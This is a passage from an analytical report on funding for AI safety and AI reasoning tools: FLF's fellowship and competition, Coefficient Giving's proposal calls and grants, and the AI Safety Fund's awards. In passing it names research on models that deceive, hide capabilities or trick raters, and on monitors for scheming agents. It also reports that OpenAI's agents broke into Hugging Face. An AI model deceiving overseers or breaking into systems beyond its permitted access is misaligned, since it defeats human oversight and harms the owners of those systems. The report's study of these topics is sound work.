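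Now suppose racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for any probability *p*. Each company will race however well it understands the other, so stopping them requires changing the payoffs, for example through an agreement with penalties. Fact-checking and forecasting tools can help in the first case, but the second needs tools for negotiating agreements and verifying that everyone keeps them, as well as a government or other body willing to enforce them.

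FLF also hopes its tools will stop narrow groups from exploiting larger, less coordinated ones. Forethought worried that coordination tools could instead help a small clique seize power. Both are possible, and the outcome probably depends on who adopts the tools first. This weakens FLF's argument, because a company can order its staff to use a new tool, while a scattered public has to be persuaded.

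### Twelve weeks and up to $50,000

The fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. FLF's job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited applications from anywhere in the world and sought entrepreneurs and early-career applicants as well as experienced professionals. FLF described the program as something between a research fellowship and a startup incubator. It offered fellows a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and guidance from experts. Fellows were to explore possible applications, draw up roadmaps, build prototypes, and finally present their work to potential funders, including FLF.

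Stipends for 30 fellows would have cost between $750,000 and $1.5 million. That excludes the office, FLF's staff, the experts' time, any computing costs, and whatever FLF spent on projects afterwards. The stipends come to $30,000–$60,000 for each of the roughly 25 projects. The average Alignment Project award was at least ten times as large, if AISI awarded that fund's full budget.

The pay was not especially low, equivalent to about $108,000–$217,000 a year. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that Anthropic will pay its fellows $100,000–$167,000 for four months, a similar length of time, which is about two and a half times FLF's weekly rate. Some of the difference is because Anthropic wants people with a PhD or equivalent research experience. Anthropic can also expect to profit from its fellows' work, since they will be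 improving the reasoning of its own model, Claude, while FLF's fellows were trying to improve the reasoning of people in general, which nobody can sell.

### What the fellows worked on

The projects fall into four groups, each of which needs a different kind of evidence that it works:

| Function | What a tool does | What would show that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Finds doubtful claims and supplies evidence or context | Readers judge claims more accurately |
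| Forecasting and scenarios | Writes questions, estimates probabilities or sets out possible futures | Forecasts beat those that people make unaided |
| Negotiation | Looks for terms that every side prefers to no deal | People reach more deals, or better ones |
| Collective decisions | Looks for proposals that opposing groups accept | Groups still support the decision later |

Oly Sourbut, a researcher at FLF, discussed a similar range of tools on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He also discussed standards for honest reasoning by AI systems, which would make AI a subject of the work as well as a tool for it.

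The fact-checking projects reportedly included AI-written Community Notes, the short corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X publishes it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, X fits a model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

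If only one political side likes a note, the model can attribute its high ratings to raters sharing the note's viewpoint, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. X normally publishes a note once that score passes 0.4, so an AI writer gains little by pleasing only one side. An AI writer can draft notes for posts that volunteers never reach.

But people still have to rate the notes, and they may not keep up with a machine that writes thousands. Free software maintainers have the same problem with AI-written bug reports. The method can also fail if both sides share a mistaken belief, because it measures agreement across viewpoints rather than truth.

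Another project was reportedly a large survey that mapped people's opinions. In Polis, an open-source tool for this, participants vote on short statements and can add their own. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. For example, if group A has 900 people and group B has 100, a statement supported by 90% of A and 10% of B has 82% support overall, while one supported by 70% of each group has 70%. A simple vote favours the first statement, but Polis multiplies the groups' rates of agreement and so favours the second, which scores 0.49 against 0.09.

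Language models can extend this by sorting opinions that people express in their own words, merging duplicates, and suggesting compromises. The risk is that vague statements, such as "AI should benefit humanity", will get the most agreement without helping a government write a law.

Negotiation tools could find deals that people miss because they won't reveal what they would accept. If a seller privately tells an AI system that she would take $80, and a buyer says he would pay $100, the system can propose $90 without telling either of them the other's limit. But each has a reason to lie. If the seller claims she needs $95, she may get a better price, but if the buyer also claims he can pay only $85, the deal fails. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal when each side's valuation is private and nobody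 subsidises the trade. AI could still make negotiation much cheaper and quicker, which would help most where people now don't negotiate at all.

### Earlier efforts, and how hard it is to tell if a tool works

FLF's program followed some much smaller ones. AI Impacts, a research group, gave $25,000 in prizes, the largest of them $7,000, for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts awards $25k for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy*. In early 2025, the funding platform Manifund and Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, held a hackathon where about 40 people built prototypes. Manifund's *AI for Epistemics Hackathon* reports that the judges saw nine projects and split $10,000 among three winners.

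The speakers who opened the hackathon argued for acting now because models had become cheap enough to check every sentence of a document or analyse every news article, and because making a working demo took little more than pasting a description into an AI coding tool. They also raised the hardest question about this work, how to tell whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just "a fun UI with knobs to play with".

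Manifund's comments on the projects show frequent doubts about how well they worked. One project was a browser extension that writes forecasting questions about the news page the user is reading. Austin Chen of Manifund liked that it led straight to creating a question on a prediction market, but wasn't sure the questions were good. Another project screened Manifund for projects worth funding. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit said he needed it. Chen found its scores unconvincing, but said he might be biased because he had tried something similar.

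A third, for making decisions, sensibly split the work between a language model and ordinary code. The model suggested the options, the factors that mattered and a weight for each factor, and the code added up the scores. The arithmetic was reliable, but even the tool's creator seemed unimpressed by the model's suggestions.

The project with the best evidence looked for errors serious enough to justify retracting a scientific paper. Its makers ran it on 100 papers, while some other teams had no working demo.

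False alarms are a serious problem for such a tool, because most papers don't deserve retraction. Suppose 20 papers in 1,000 do, and a tool catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would correctly flag 18 papers and wrongly flag 98, so about five in six flags would be false. A scientist who checked a few flagged papers would soon stop using it.

### After the fellowship

FLF hoped some projects would become new organisations and offered to help start them. It is unclear how many did, how many found other funders, and how many stopped. Those outcomes would be the strongest evidence of what FLF and others valued after seeing the results. FLF doesn't appear to have announced a second cohort.

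FLF returned to the subject in June 2026 with a competition. In *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, Sourbut and Jacobson (2026) asked for ways to use AI to build reliable bodies of knowledge about disputed questions. They think good investigations are rare mainly because the work takes so much diligence and time, and that AI can supply both. Existing AI research tools mostly produce something for one user, but FLF wanted work that other people could check, combine and extend.

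FLF (2026) divided the task into three layers. Ingestion turns articles, papers and videos into separate claims. Structure records who made each claim and what supports or contradicts it. Assessment is deciding what to believe or what to investigate next. Keeping the layers separate would let people with different assessments share the other two layers and find where they disagree.

Entrants had three cases to work on:

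- **The origin of COVID-19.** In 2024 Saar Wilf, founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, and Peter Miller held a $100,000 debate on this question. After more than 15 hours of argument, both judges decided that the virus had come from animals.
- **Whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a black hole that destroys the Earth.** Physicists consider the matter closed, so the challenge was to show what their confidence depends on and where the argument is weakest.
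- **Whether eggs are good for you.** FLF chose this because it is vague, like many everyday questions. An investigator first has to work out what to ask, for whom, and what evidence would answer it.

The COVID-19 case shows why structure might help. Six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence gave answers that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. A Bayesian analysis starts with odds and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence, so small disagreements compound. Two analysts who differ by a factor of 14 on each of 20 pieces of evidence end up about 23 orders of magnitude apart. A tool that set their factors side by side would show whether they disagree about everything or just a few crucial points. Rootclaim also complained that the debate favoured whoever had memorised more, an advantage that a searchable record would reduce.

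FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Entries were due by 19 July, and anyone who sent a plan by 21 June could find out whether it seemed on track for a prize. FLF asked judges to try each entry on a question they cared about and to compare it with what an ordinary AI research tool or a careful investigation with Claude Code would produce. It also asked them to prefer a clear method with a rough prototype to a polished product whose workings were obscure. FLF planned to test entries on other difficult cases too, so a tool that was excellent only for studying eggs would not win.

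This standard is hard to meet because commercial AI keeps improving. A tool could be well ahead of the alternatives when its maker started work and no better than them by the deadline. FLF partly allowed for this by favouring methods that would improve along with the underlying models.

On 1 October, FLF said it had awarded more than $200,000 and was "still investing in this space". One $5,000 prize went to Bruce Lewis for HowTruthful, a website for laying out arguments. Each page has one statement, which the user rates from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, and a list of points for and against it. Each point has its own page in the same format, so a reader can follow an argument through every level.

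Lewis (2026), in *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest*, says he had always rejected AI for the site because he wanted people to judge the truth for themselves. He changed his mind because of FLF's three layers: ingestion, structure and assessment. His entry used AI for the first two and left assessment to people. It breaks an essay or video into statements, links those that support or oppose each other, and cites the exact moment in a video when someone made a claim. It also has to make every statement understandable without its context, so that "It looks blue", for example, becomes "The sky looks blue".

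In the passage Lewis quotes from the results, FLF called the entry "promising" and commented more on its interface than on its use of AI. Some judges found the minimal design charming, others didn't, and FLF noted that judges had disagreed about interfaces more generally. FLF also wanted more work on the parts that would let many people use the site together. Lewis has since made it easier to publish a whole tree of arguments and to build on someone else's.

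### Whether anyone will use these tools

Lewis had sometimes wondered whether he was working on something that "nobody cares about", and found the prize reassuring. It shows that a funder cares, but is little evidence that users do. HowTruthful's paid version costs $10 a year, so the prize equals a year's income from 500 subscribers.

People in the field have raised this doubt. One winning project at the hackathon found where comments on LessWrong disputed the posts above them, and highlighted the disputed text. A judge thought it unfortunate that its maker had chosen the website that already had the most support for this kind of thing. Tools for careful reasoners tend to attract people who already reason carefully, and FLF's call described its ideal user as "the truly epistemically discerning consumer". Even some of these users may be hard to please. When a commenter on LessWrong's copy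 of the hackathon report, *AI for Epistemics Hackathon*, shared a tool that used the site's articles to answer questions, another reader found the first result disappointing. The maker replied that he had meant it as a sounding board for questions about rationality, a much narrower use.

FLF's publicity reached a similar audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 439* advertised the competition at FLF's request, and the blog's author had also written a detailed account of the COVID-19 debate. Advertising there was a sensible way to find entrants, but it won't show whether a minister or a newspaper editor would use what the entrants built.

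One reply, from the hackathon's opening speeches, is that people will use AI to make decisions anyway, because those who don't will fall behind. If so, nobody has to create demand for AI advice, and the aim should be to make the advice better. This argument is persuasive for AI in general but less so for separate epistemic tools, because someone who already asks a chatbot for advice may never open a second program to check it. The most effective approach may be to improve the chatbot, as Anthropic's fellows will try to do.

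FLF expects that it and similar organisations would be eager early adopters of the tools, and says that good work could influence how it spends "millions of dollars per year". A tool could be worth funding for a few users with large budgets, even if it never becomes popular. But if its main user is also its funder, that use is weak evidence that anyone else wants it.

Low sales don't settle the question either. Hundreds of millions of people read Wikipedia for free, and an epistemic tool could likewise be very useful but earn almost nothing. This is the usual argument for funding a public good. To distinguish such a tool from one nobody wants, a funder would have to check how many people keep using it when it is free.

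Even if AI tools work well, people who rely on them to weigh evidence may get worse at doing it themselves, a problem the podcast with Sourbut covered under the heading "Human use and atrophy". Lewis's decision to leave the ratings to people is one response, but it limits how much time his tool can save, since the user still has to read and judge every statement.

### What the small sums reveal

FLF called this work potentially decisive and spent at most $1.5 million on stipends, then a little over $200,000 on prizes. Without knowing FLF's total budget, we can't tell whether this was a small part of its spending or most of it, so we can't conclude from these sums alone that FLF didn't mean what it said.

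FLF may have paid so little for prototypes because they are cheap to build. A prototype needs a capable programmer and some model credits, and 12 weeks' pay covers most of that. Testing whether the prototype helps people costs more. If users answer 60% of questions correctly without a tool and 65% with it, a trial in which each person answers one question would need nearly 3,000 people to detect the difference reliably. Paying them $10 each would cost about $29,000, more than the smallest stipend. The low cost of building prototypes therefore doesn't explain why a promising one would go without a larger grant afterwards.

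It may also be too early for large grants. When EA Funds, a group of charitable funds, announced a new fund for work on transformative AI, it argued that large grants to established organisations depend on the small grants that got those organisations started. That argument fits this field, which Manifund described as nascent and in which the same people keep appearing. Chen and Stuhlmüller, whose organisations held the hackathon, also advised on FLF's competition. So did Ben Goldhaber, who attended the hackathon and later left FLF.

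The competition offers a rough test of this explanation. FLF said it would happily enlarge the prize pool if it received a lot of strong work, and estimated a 75% chance that anyone who won $50,000 would also get an offer of further paid work. The total it announced was just above the original $200,000. If FLF meant what it said, the prizes were probably limited more by a shortage of strong entries than by a shortage of money. Lewis reports that about 200 people joined the competition's online forum, but not all of them will have entered, so the success rate is unknown.

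A young organisation can sometimes get a large grant, as Resolution did with $160 million. But Resolution's founders already had a record in alignment research, while a fellow leaving FLF's program had a 12-week-old prototype to show.

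## Philanthropic requests for proposals: Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund

Coefficient Giving, which made the $160 million grant to Resolution, gives far more to AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, lists 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025, worth about $400 million. That is over 70% of the total it lists for eleven funders. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

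The AI Safety Fund is far smaller than Coefficient Giving. AI developers and philanthropies set it up in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. But both funders have invited proposals from anyone and named some of the winners, so outsiders can compare what they asked for with some of what they funded.

### A call with stars and daggers

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research in 2025. It planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications arrived. Grants would usually be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for anything from model usage to a new research organisation. Applicants first sent 300 words. Coefficient aimed to reply within two weeks, and to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal.

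The call was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding, so Coefficient encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. A count of applications would therefore overstate how many researchers were ready to start.

Coefficient listed 21 research areas, with a star next to those it was especially eager to fund and a dagger next to those for which it would set a high bar. It advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid those with a dagger and ideally pick one with a star. None of the other calls covered so far ranks its areas this openly.

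| Group of areas | What the research does | Areas | Starred | Unmarked | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | One team makes an AI system follow its rules and another looks for failures | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | Studies when models deceive people or hide what they can do | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model transparency | Examines what happens inside a model | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
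| Trust from first principles | Predicts behaviour from theory, including very rare failures | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | Clarifies the risks and looks for entirely new plans | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 21 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

Coefficient listed more areas under transparency than under any other heading, but it starred only one of those seven, so counting areas would overstate how much it prioritized transparency. The starred area was practical uses of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Coefficient wrote that such uses had so far been limited and that interpretability had seldom beaten methods that treat the model as a closed box. It seems to have wanted proof that the field was useful more than additional theory or benchmarks.

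The stars also depend on who evaluated the applications. Coefficient warned that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to identify the most important research objectively. Max Nadeau, one of its program officers, used to research the robustness of machine learning, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's page for people who want to train as grantmakers there. That subject is close to half the starred areas. Favouring familiar areas is sensible, since evaluators make fewer mistakes in fields they know, but it means the stars partly reflect the funder's own expertise.

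Coefficient put a dagger on some work it considered important. It issued the call to find safety methods for AI agents of roughly human ability, and methods that would still work on systems far more capable than people. It suspected that many existing techniques would fail on the more capable systems, and called it an "important and salient possibility" that no approach under discussion would be enough. It still put a dagger on new approaches to that problem, probably because it expected few good proposals or found them hard to judge.

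The grant to Resolution supports this reading. Resolution's work on aligning superintelligent systems arguably fits the daggered area better than any starred one. Coefficient made the grant outside the 2025 call and gave four times what it had planned to spend through the call, so a high bar evidently didn't mean a small budget for anyone who cleared it.

### What changed since the first call

Open Philanthropy had tried an open call for alignment research before. In a draft of it, Open Philanthropy offered up to $750,000 over as long as two years, with a deadline of 1 December 2021, though the final terms may have differed. Open Philanthropy reports that this call led to grants of $15,700,072, and names 23 recipients by research direction:

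| Research direction | Recipients named | Closest match in the 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | No area of its own, though several concern deception |
| Better use of human feedback | 7 | One unmarked area, on how models might exploit it |
| Interpretability | 5 | Seven areas, one starred and one daggered |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | Partly a separate call on testing AI capabilities |
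| Other | 1 | |

If the list is complete, the average grant was about $683,000. If the final call also kept the draft's limit, most recipients must have received nearly the maximum, because the average is so close to it. Grant sizes would then reflect Open Philanthropy's rules much more than its preferences among directions.

The biggest change concerns training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers they would rate highly. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the method. By 2025 it worried that models would learn to trick the raters, and it doubted that the method would work on very capable systems. In the meantime, AI companies had made human feedback a standard part of training, so they had good reason to pay for improvements themselves. Coefficient may have dropped the subject for either reason.

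Interpretability is the only direction that clearly continued, and it grew from one heading to seven areas. Most of the new subjects concern models that act as agents or might mislead their developers. Much of this work would have been hard to do in 2021, because models then could barely act on their own.

Open Philanthropy also stated in the draft that it would not renew these grants, although it might invite outstanding recipients to apply for larger ones. If it kept that rule, readers can't judge how a project went from the lack of a renewal. At least one recipient, Surya Ganguli of Stanford, later received support from another funder. Open Philanthropy funded him for interpretability, and he shares one of the Alignment Project's grants for work on how models learn.

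### How much Coefficient spent, and on what

In a job advertisement from late 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that its technical AI safety team had made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make over $130 million in 2025. The MATS page later gave the 2025 total as more than $150 million. Coefficient's giving across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare, rose from $650 million to over $1 billion. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger 2026) gives this increase as more than 50%. Technical AI safety's share therefore rose from about 6% to nearly 15%. The rising share is better evidence of a growing preference than the team's total, which could have risen just because Coefficient had more to give.

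The $40 million for 2024 is over three times Transformer's figure of roughly $12 million, which looked small next to the Alignment Project when it launched. Transformer counted only funding for technical alignment and oversight, and the team may fund other work too. Transformer could also have missed grants that Coefficient hadn't published.

If the 2025 call spent what Coefficient planned, it accounted for a little over a quarter of the team's grants that year. The rest went to general support for research organisations, to new organisations and to projects that came in by other routes. These grants vary enormously in size:

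- The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for an academic team that wants to make AI agents safer and more reliable.
- Open Philanthropy lists two grants to Timaeus, totalling $1,557,000, for operating expenses, and one of $660,000 to MATS Research.
- FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research, received $12 million to give to other researchers, according to its page *Grantmaking*.
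- Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, announced $50 million for two years.

Testing whether the awards favoured the starred areas would require matching each award to the 21 areas, which is difficult when grants are for general support. Timaeus studies how training data and a model's design affect what the model learns, which is closest to an unstarred area, but a grant for operating expenses can pay for anything the organisation does. Redwood Research is a clearer example. Smith (2026) writes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient helped Redwood get started and still funds it. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody classifying Redwood's early grants would have put them under incident investigation.

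Coefficient's records list the grant to FAR.AI as one award, but FAR.AI decides who gets the money. It has considered only researchers nominated by established experts, because it lacks the staff to evaluate everyone. The choice of recipients therefore partly reflects the nominators' preferences.

### What the database leaves out

Coefficient doesn't publish every grant. In *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, explained that staff first decide whether to publish a grant. A communications team then drafts a description, the grant's investigator approves it, and the recipient sometimes reviews it too. Recipients can ask for a delay, for example until they have put out a press release, and backlogs add more time. Coefficient may also put several similar grants on one page, so counting pages could undercount grants.

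The gap may have been very large in 2025. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, an attempt to total this kind of giving, thought the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. In mid-2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* took its $400 million figure from published grants, and its compiler says the unpublished total is unknown. If half were still missing, the true figure would be about $800 million, leaving only about a fifth of Coefficient's giving for all its other causes, so Coefficient had probably published much of the backlog by then.

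The missing grants may also differ from the published ones. A new organisation may want to delay an announcement, and some grantees working on security may prefer never to have one. If so, the database would underrepresent new and sensitive work, and a ranking based on it would put established research too high.

### When staff are scarcer than money

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grantmakers responsible for $130 million a year, or over $40 million each. According to the job advertisement, they had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, and more staff would let Coefficient reopen the call, perhaps permanently. By spring 2026 Coefficient said people were its biggest bottleneck in AI safety and biosecurity, ahead of funding.

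A funder with too few staff will favour large, familiar recipients, so its awards will make it look less interested in small academic projects than it is. Suppose a grantmaker needs 80 hours to renew a $10 million grant to a familiar organisation, and 30 hours to investigate a $400,000 grant to an academic. That is $125,000 per hour of staff time for the renewal and about $13,000 for the academic grant. Even if the funder thinks each dollar does five times as much good in the academic's hands, an hour spent on the renewal still does nearly twice as much good.

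Coefficient has nevertheless moved towards creating new organisations, which takes even more staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, one of its grantmakers distinguishes this work, which involves finding a gap, designing a project and recruiting a founder, from answering proposals and renewing past grants. Coefficient made the shift because it thought there was little time before transformative AI and hadn't received good applications for many important gaps. To make room, it had to close a call for proposals, apparently the one on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026 according to a copy of the notice on Longterm Wiki.

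Closing that call is unusually good evidence of a preference, because Coefficient gave up something it valued for something it valued more. The grantmaker writes that they would rather have had the staff for both. The post gives examples of what Coefficient wanted to create: a credible scorecard of AI companies, better ways to monitor models' written reasoning, technology for verifying agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. All are about checking AI systems or the companies that build them. Anyone following only Coefficient's open calls would have missed this change.

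A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic funder, found the shortage of staff hard to believe. He could name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. His fund hires people for a month or two and allocates millions of dollars based on common-sense judgements. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that his fund should stop if it doesn't.

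The grantmaker replied that an organisation Coefficient thinks well of may still need money. It may be trying to depend less on Coefficient, or its next project may be good but weaker than the alternatives. Coefficient may also have funded it recently and have no time for another look, or may have it waiting in a queue. Only the comparison with alternatives is a judgement about priorities. But the reply doesn't fully answer the commenter, because a quick grant to an organisation in the queue would need little more than the temporary staff he described. It is a better defence of Coefficient's choice to spend its own staff time on creating new organisations.

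### Governance, biosecurity and health

Alignment is only part of Coefficient's defensive work. In the governance call, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in six subject areas and warned that the money might come from any of more than 20 other philanthropists, so an award could reflect the preferences of a donor whom Coefficient only advised. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* noted that the organization had already funded a number of training programs in technical alignment. It suggested that training in computing policy and in information security for advanced models might be relatively neglected. This suggestion, like the Alignment Project's list, ranks subjects by how little attention they get.

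It is hard to tell how much of Coefficient's money goes to biosecurity. In its spring 2026 recruitment post, Coefficient expects a total of about $1 billion for the year for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined. In the May post, the forecast is around $1 billion for AI alone, just from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give. Both figures are round forecasts, so they are compatible with a biosecurity budget of $100 million or more, though taken literally they would leave almost nothing for it. They also don't show how much Coefficient spends on forecasting or reasoning tools, so they can't be used to rank any of these areas against alignment.

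A 2026 call on health is more informative about Coefficient's attitude to AI tools. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) reports that Coefficient expected to allocate $10–30 million to help ensure that AI improves health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The call covered research, policy, implementation and field-building, but expressly excluded developing new AI tools for particular health outcomes. Coefficient may expect companies and other health funders to build those tools anyway.

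### Who runs the AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced AI. They also backed the AI Safety Fund, together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

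The Forum, the industry body of the companies whose models the grants examine, therefore now controls the remaining money. It may still fund research that is awkward for its members, because companies gain credibility from outside tests and need good ones for their own safety decisions. But the change removed a safeguard that the fund's founders had thought worth having, and the Forum hasn't said in its grant announcements what replaced it.

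The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in 2024 without an open competition. In the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian said it had approached the recipients itself to develop ways of testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities and other risks. The fund would pay only for research on already deployed versions of those models. That rule excluded work on unreleased models, where dangers may appear first, and left little room for projects that used AI to protect something else.

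The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two biological benchmarks from the fund's early work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions that test how well a model can help with practical problems in virology. Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts about bacterial threats and a method for finding where a model's help would matter most. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can use the virology test, but Nemesys' release had to wait for a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

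Outside the fund, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, are paying for a study that compares how well two groups of novices carry out a laboratory procedure, one with help from an AI model and the other with only the internet. Independent experts review the findings before publication. In biosecurity, there can be good reasons to keep even the results of funded work out of the public record.

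### Eleven awards from over 100 proposals

The fund opened competitions in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, meaning text, images and other material that AI produces. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives January 2025 as the closing date and mentions only the first three subjects.

In December 2025, almost eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million between them. They came from over 100 proposals, so at most 11% succeeded, a slightly better rate than at the Alignment Project. The average grant was over $450,000, but the Forum didn't publish individual amounts. It gave the project titles, from which the classifications below come:

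| Recipient | Project | Main subject | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | AI agents | Object |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | AI agents | Object |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | AI agents | Object |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | AI agents | Object |
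| California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of certain protein-based threats | Biosecurity | Tool |
| Faculty AI | Automated testing for biosecurity risks | Biosecurity | Object |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Biosecurity | Object |
| Morgan State University | How people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI | Cybersecurity | Doubtful |
| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and human study on industrial control systems | Cybersecurity | Object |
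| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Cybersecurity | Object |
| FAR.AI | The gap between safety measures and attackers in language models | General | Object |

AI agents received four awards, and biosecurity and cybersecurity received three each. That lead isn't meaningful, because two projects could be classified differently. SecureBio's project could equally count as biosecurity, which would put that subject first, and the Illinois project could count under agents instead of cybersecurity. None of the titles concerns synthetic content. The fund may have received no good proposals on it, or it may have lost interest.

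The fund had supported both SecureBio and Nemesys before, which makes them the clearest cases of renewal in its record. Nemesys changed subject, from bacteria to the systems that control factories and power plants, but it is still building a benchmark. The fund seems to have valued Nemesys's skill at measuring dangerous capabilities more than its knowledge of one danger. That would suit the companies behind the fund, whose safety teams need such tests for every new model.

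The Forum says it will spend the fund's remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, but it hasn't named any. The fund's whole budget since 2023 is about 2.5% of the AI safety grants Coefficient published for 2025 alone, and OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project was about three-quarters as large as the fund. If AI companies prefer to support outside research through other channels, the Safety Fund's awards are weak evidence of where the companies' money is going.

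### AI as a defensive tool, and AI as the thing studied

In this comparison of the two funders, an award means money given to a named recipient through an open call. This excludes the Safety Fund's first round, general support for organisations, and money that FAR.AI passed on. The comparison covers the 23 recipients from Coefficient's earlier call that Open Philanthropy published together, and 11 from the Safety Fund's second round. An award counts as a tool only if its main product would use AI to protect something other than an AI system. Apollo's monitors, for example, count as a study of AI because they guard against other AI.

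| | Coefficient's earlier call | AI Safety Fund, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Awards counted | 23 | 11 |
| Clearly AI as a tool | 0 (0%) | 1 (9%) |
| Doubtful | 8 (35%) | 1 (9%) |
| Clearly AI as the object | 15 (65%) | 9 (82%) |

The Safety Fund's doubtful case is Morgan State's project, which measures how much AI helps people who do cybersecurity work but doesn't seem to build the AI. Coefficient's eight doubtful cases are the recipients under truthful and honest AI. They fit more naturally as studies of AI, because the call was meant to make AI systems themselves safer. They are doubtful because a model that doesn't mislead its users would also help them judge what is true, as the Future of Life Foundation's tools try to do.

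Which funder appears to favor tools more depends on how these cases are classified. If they all count as studies of AI, tools make up 9% of the Safety Fund's awards and 0% of Coefficient's. If they all count as tools, the shares are 18% and 35%. Because a single award moves the Safety Fund's share by nine percentage points, and the two calls were about three years apart, the counts support only the conclusion that both funders paid mostly for research on AI systems.

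The 2025 call from Coefficient's technical team points the same way, since all 21 of its areas concern the safety of AI systems. Coefficient's biosecurity team could be funding AI that detects pathogens, but these counts would not include it. A researcher with such a detector had no obvious area to apply under in the technical call, and would have had to look elsewhere at Coefficient or try the Safety Fund, as the Caltech team did. The low shares therefore mostly reflect how the funders wrote their calls, and much less which of the submitted proposals their reviewers preferred.

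## The OpenAI Foundation: a $25 billion pledge and the grants made so far

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. This is about 2,500 times the AI Safety Fund's whole budget. The Institute for Progress cited the commitment when it opened its 2026 call. A search on 4 December 2026 found only one resilience grant with a named recipient and an amount, $17.2 million for detecting new pathogens, though others may exist.

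### How the foundation got its money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and hold shares worth about $130 billion. The stake is 26%, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The nonprofit will also get more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

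The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The foundation can't spend shares in a private company like cash. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, Inside Philanthropy reports, and a listing could make the shares easier to sell.

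### What the pledge commits the foundation to

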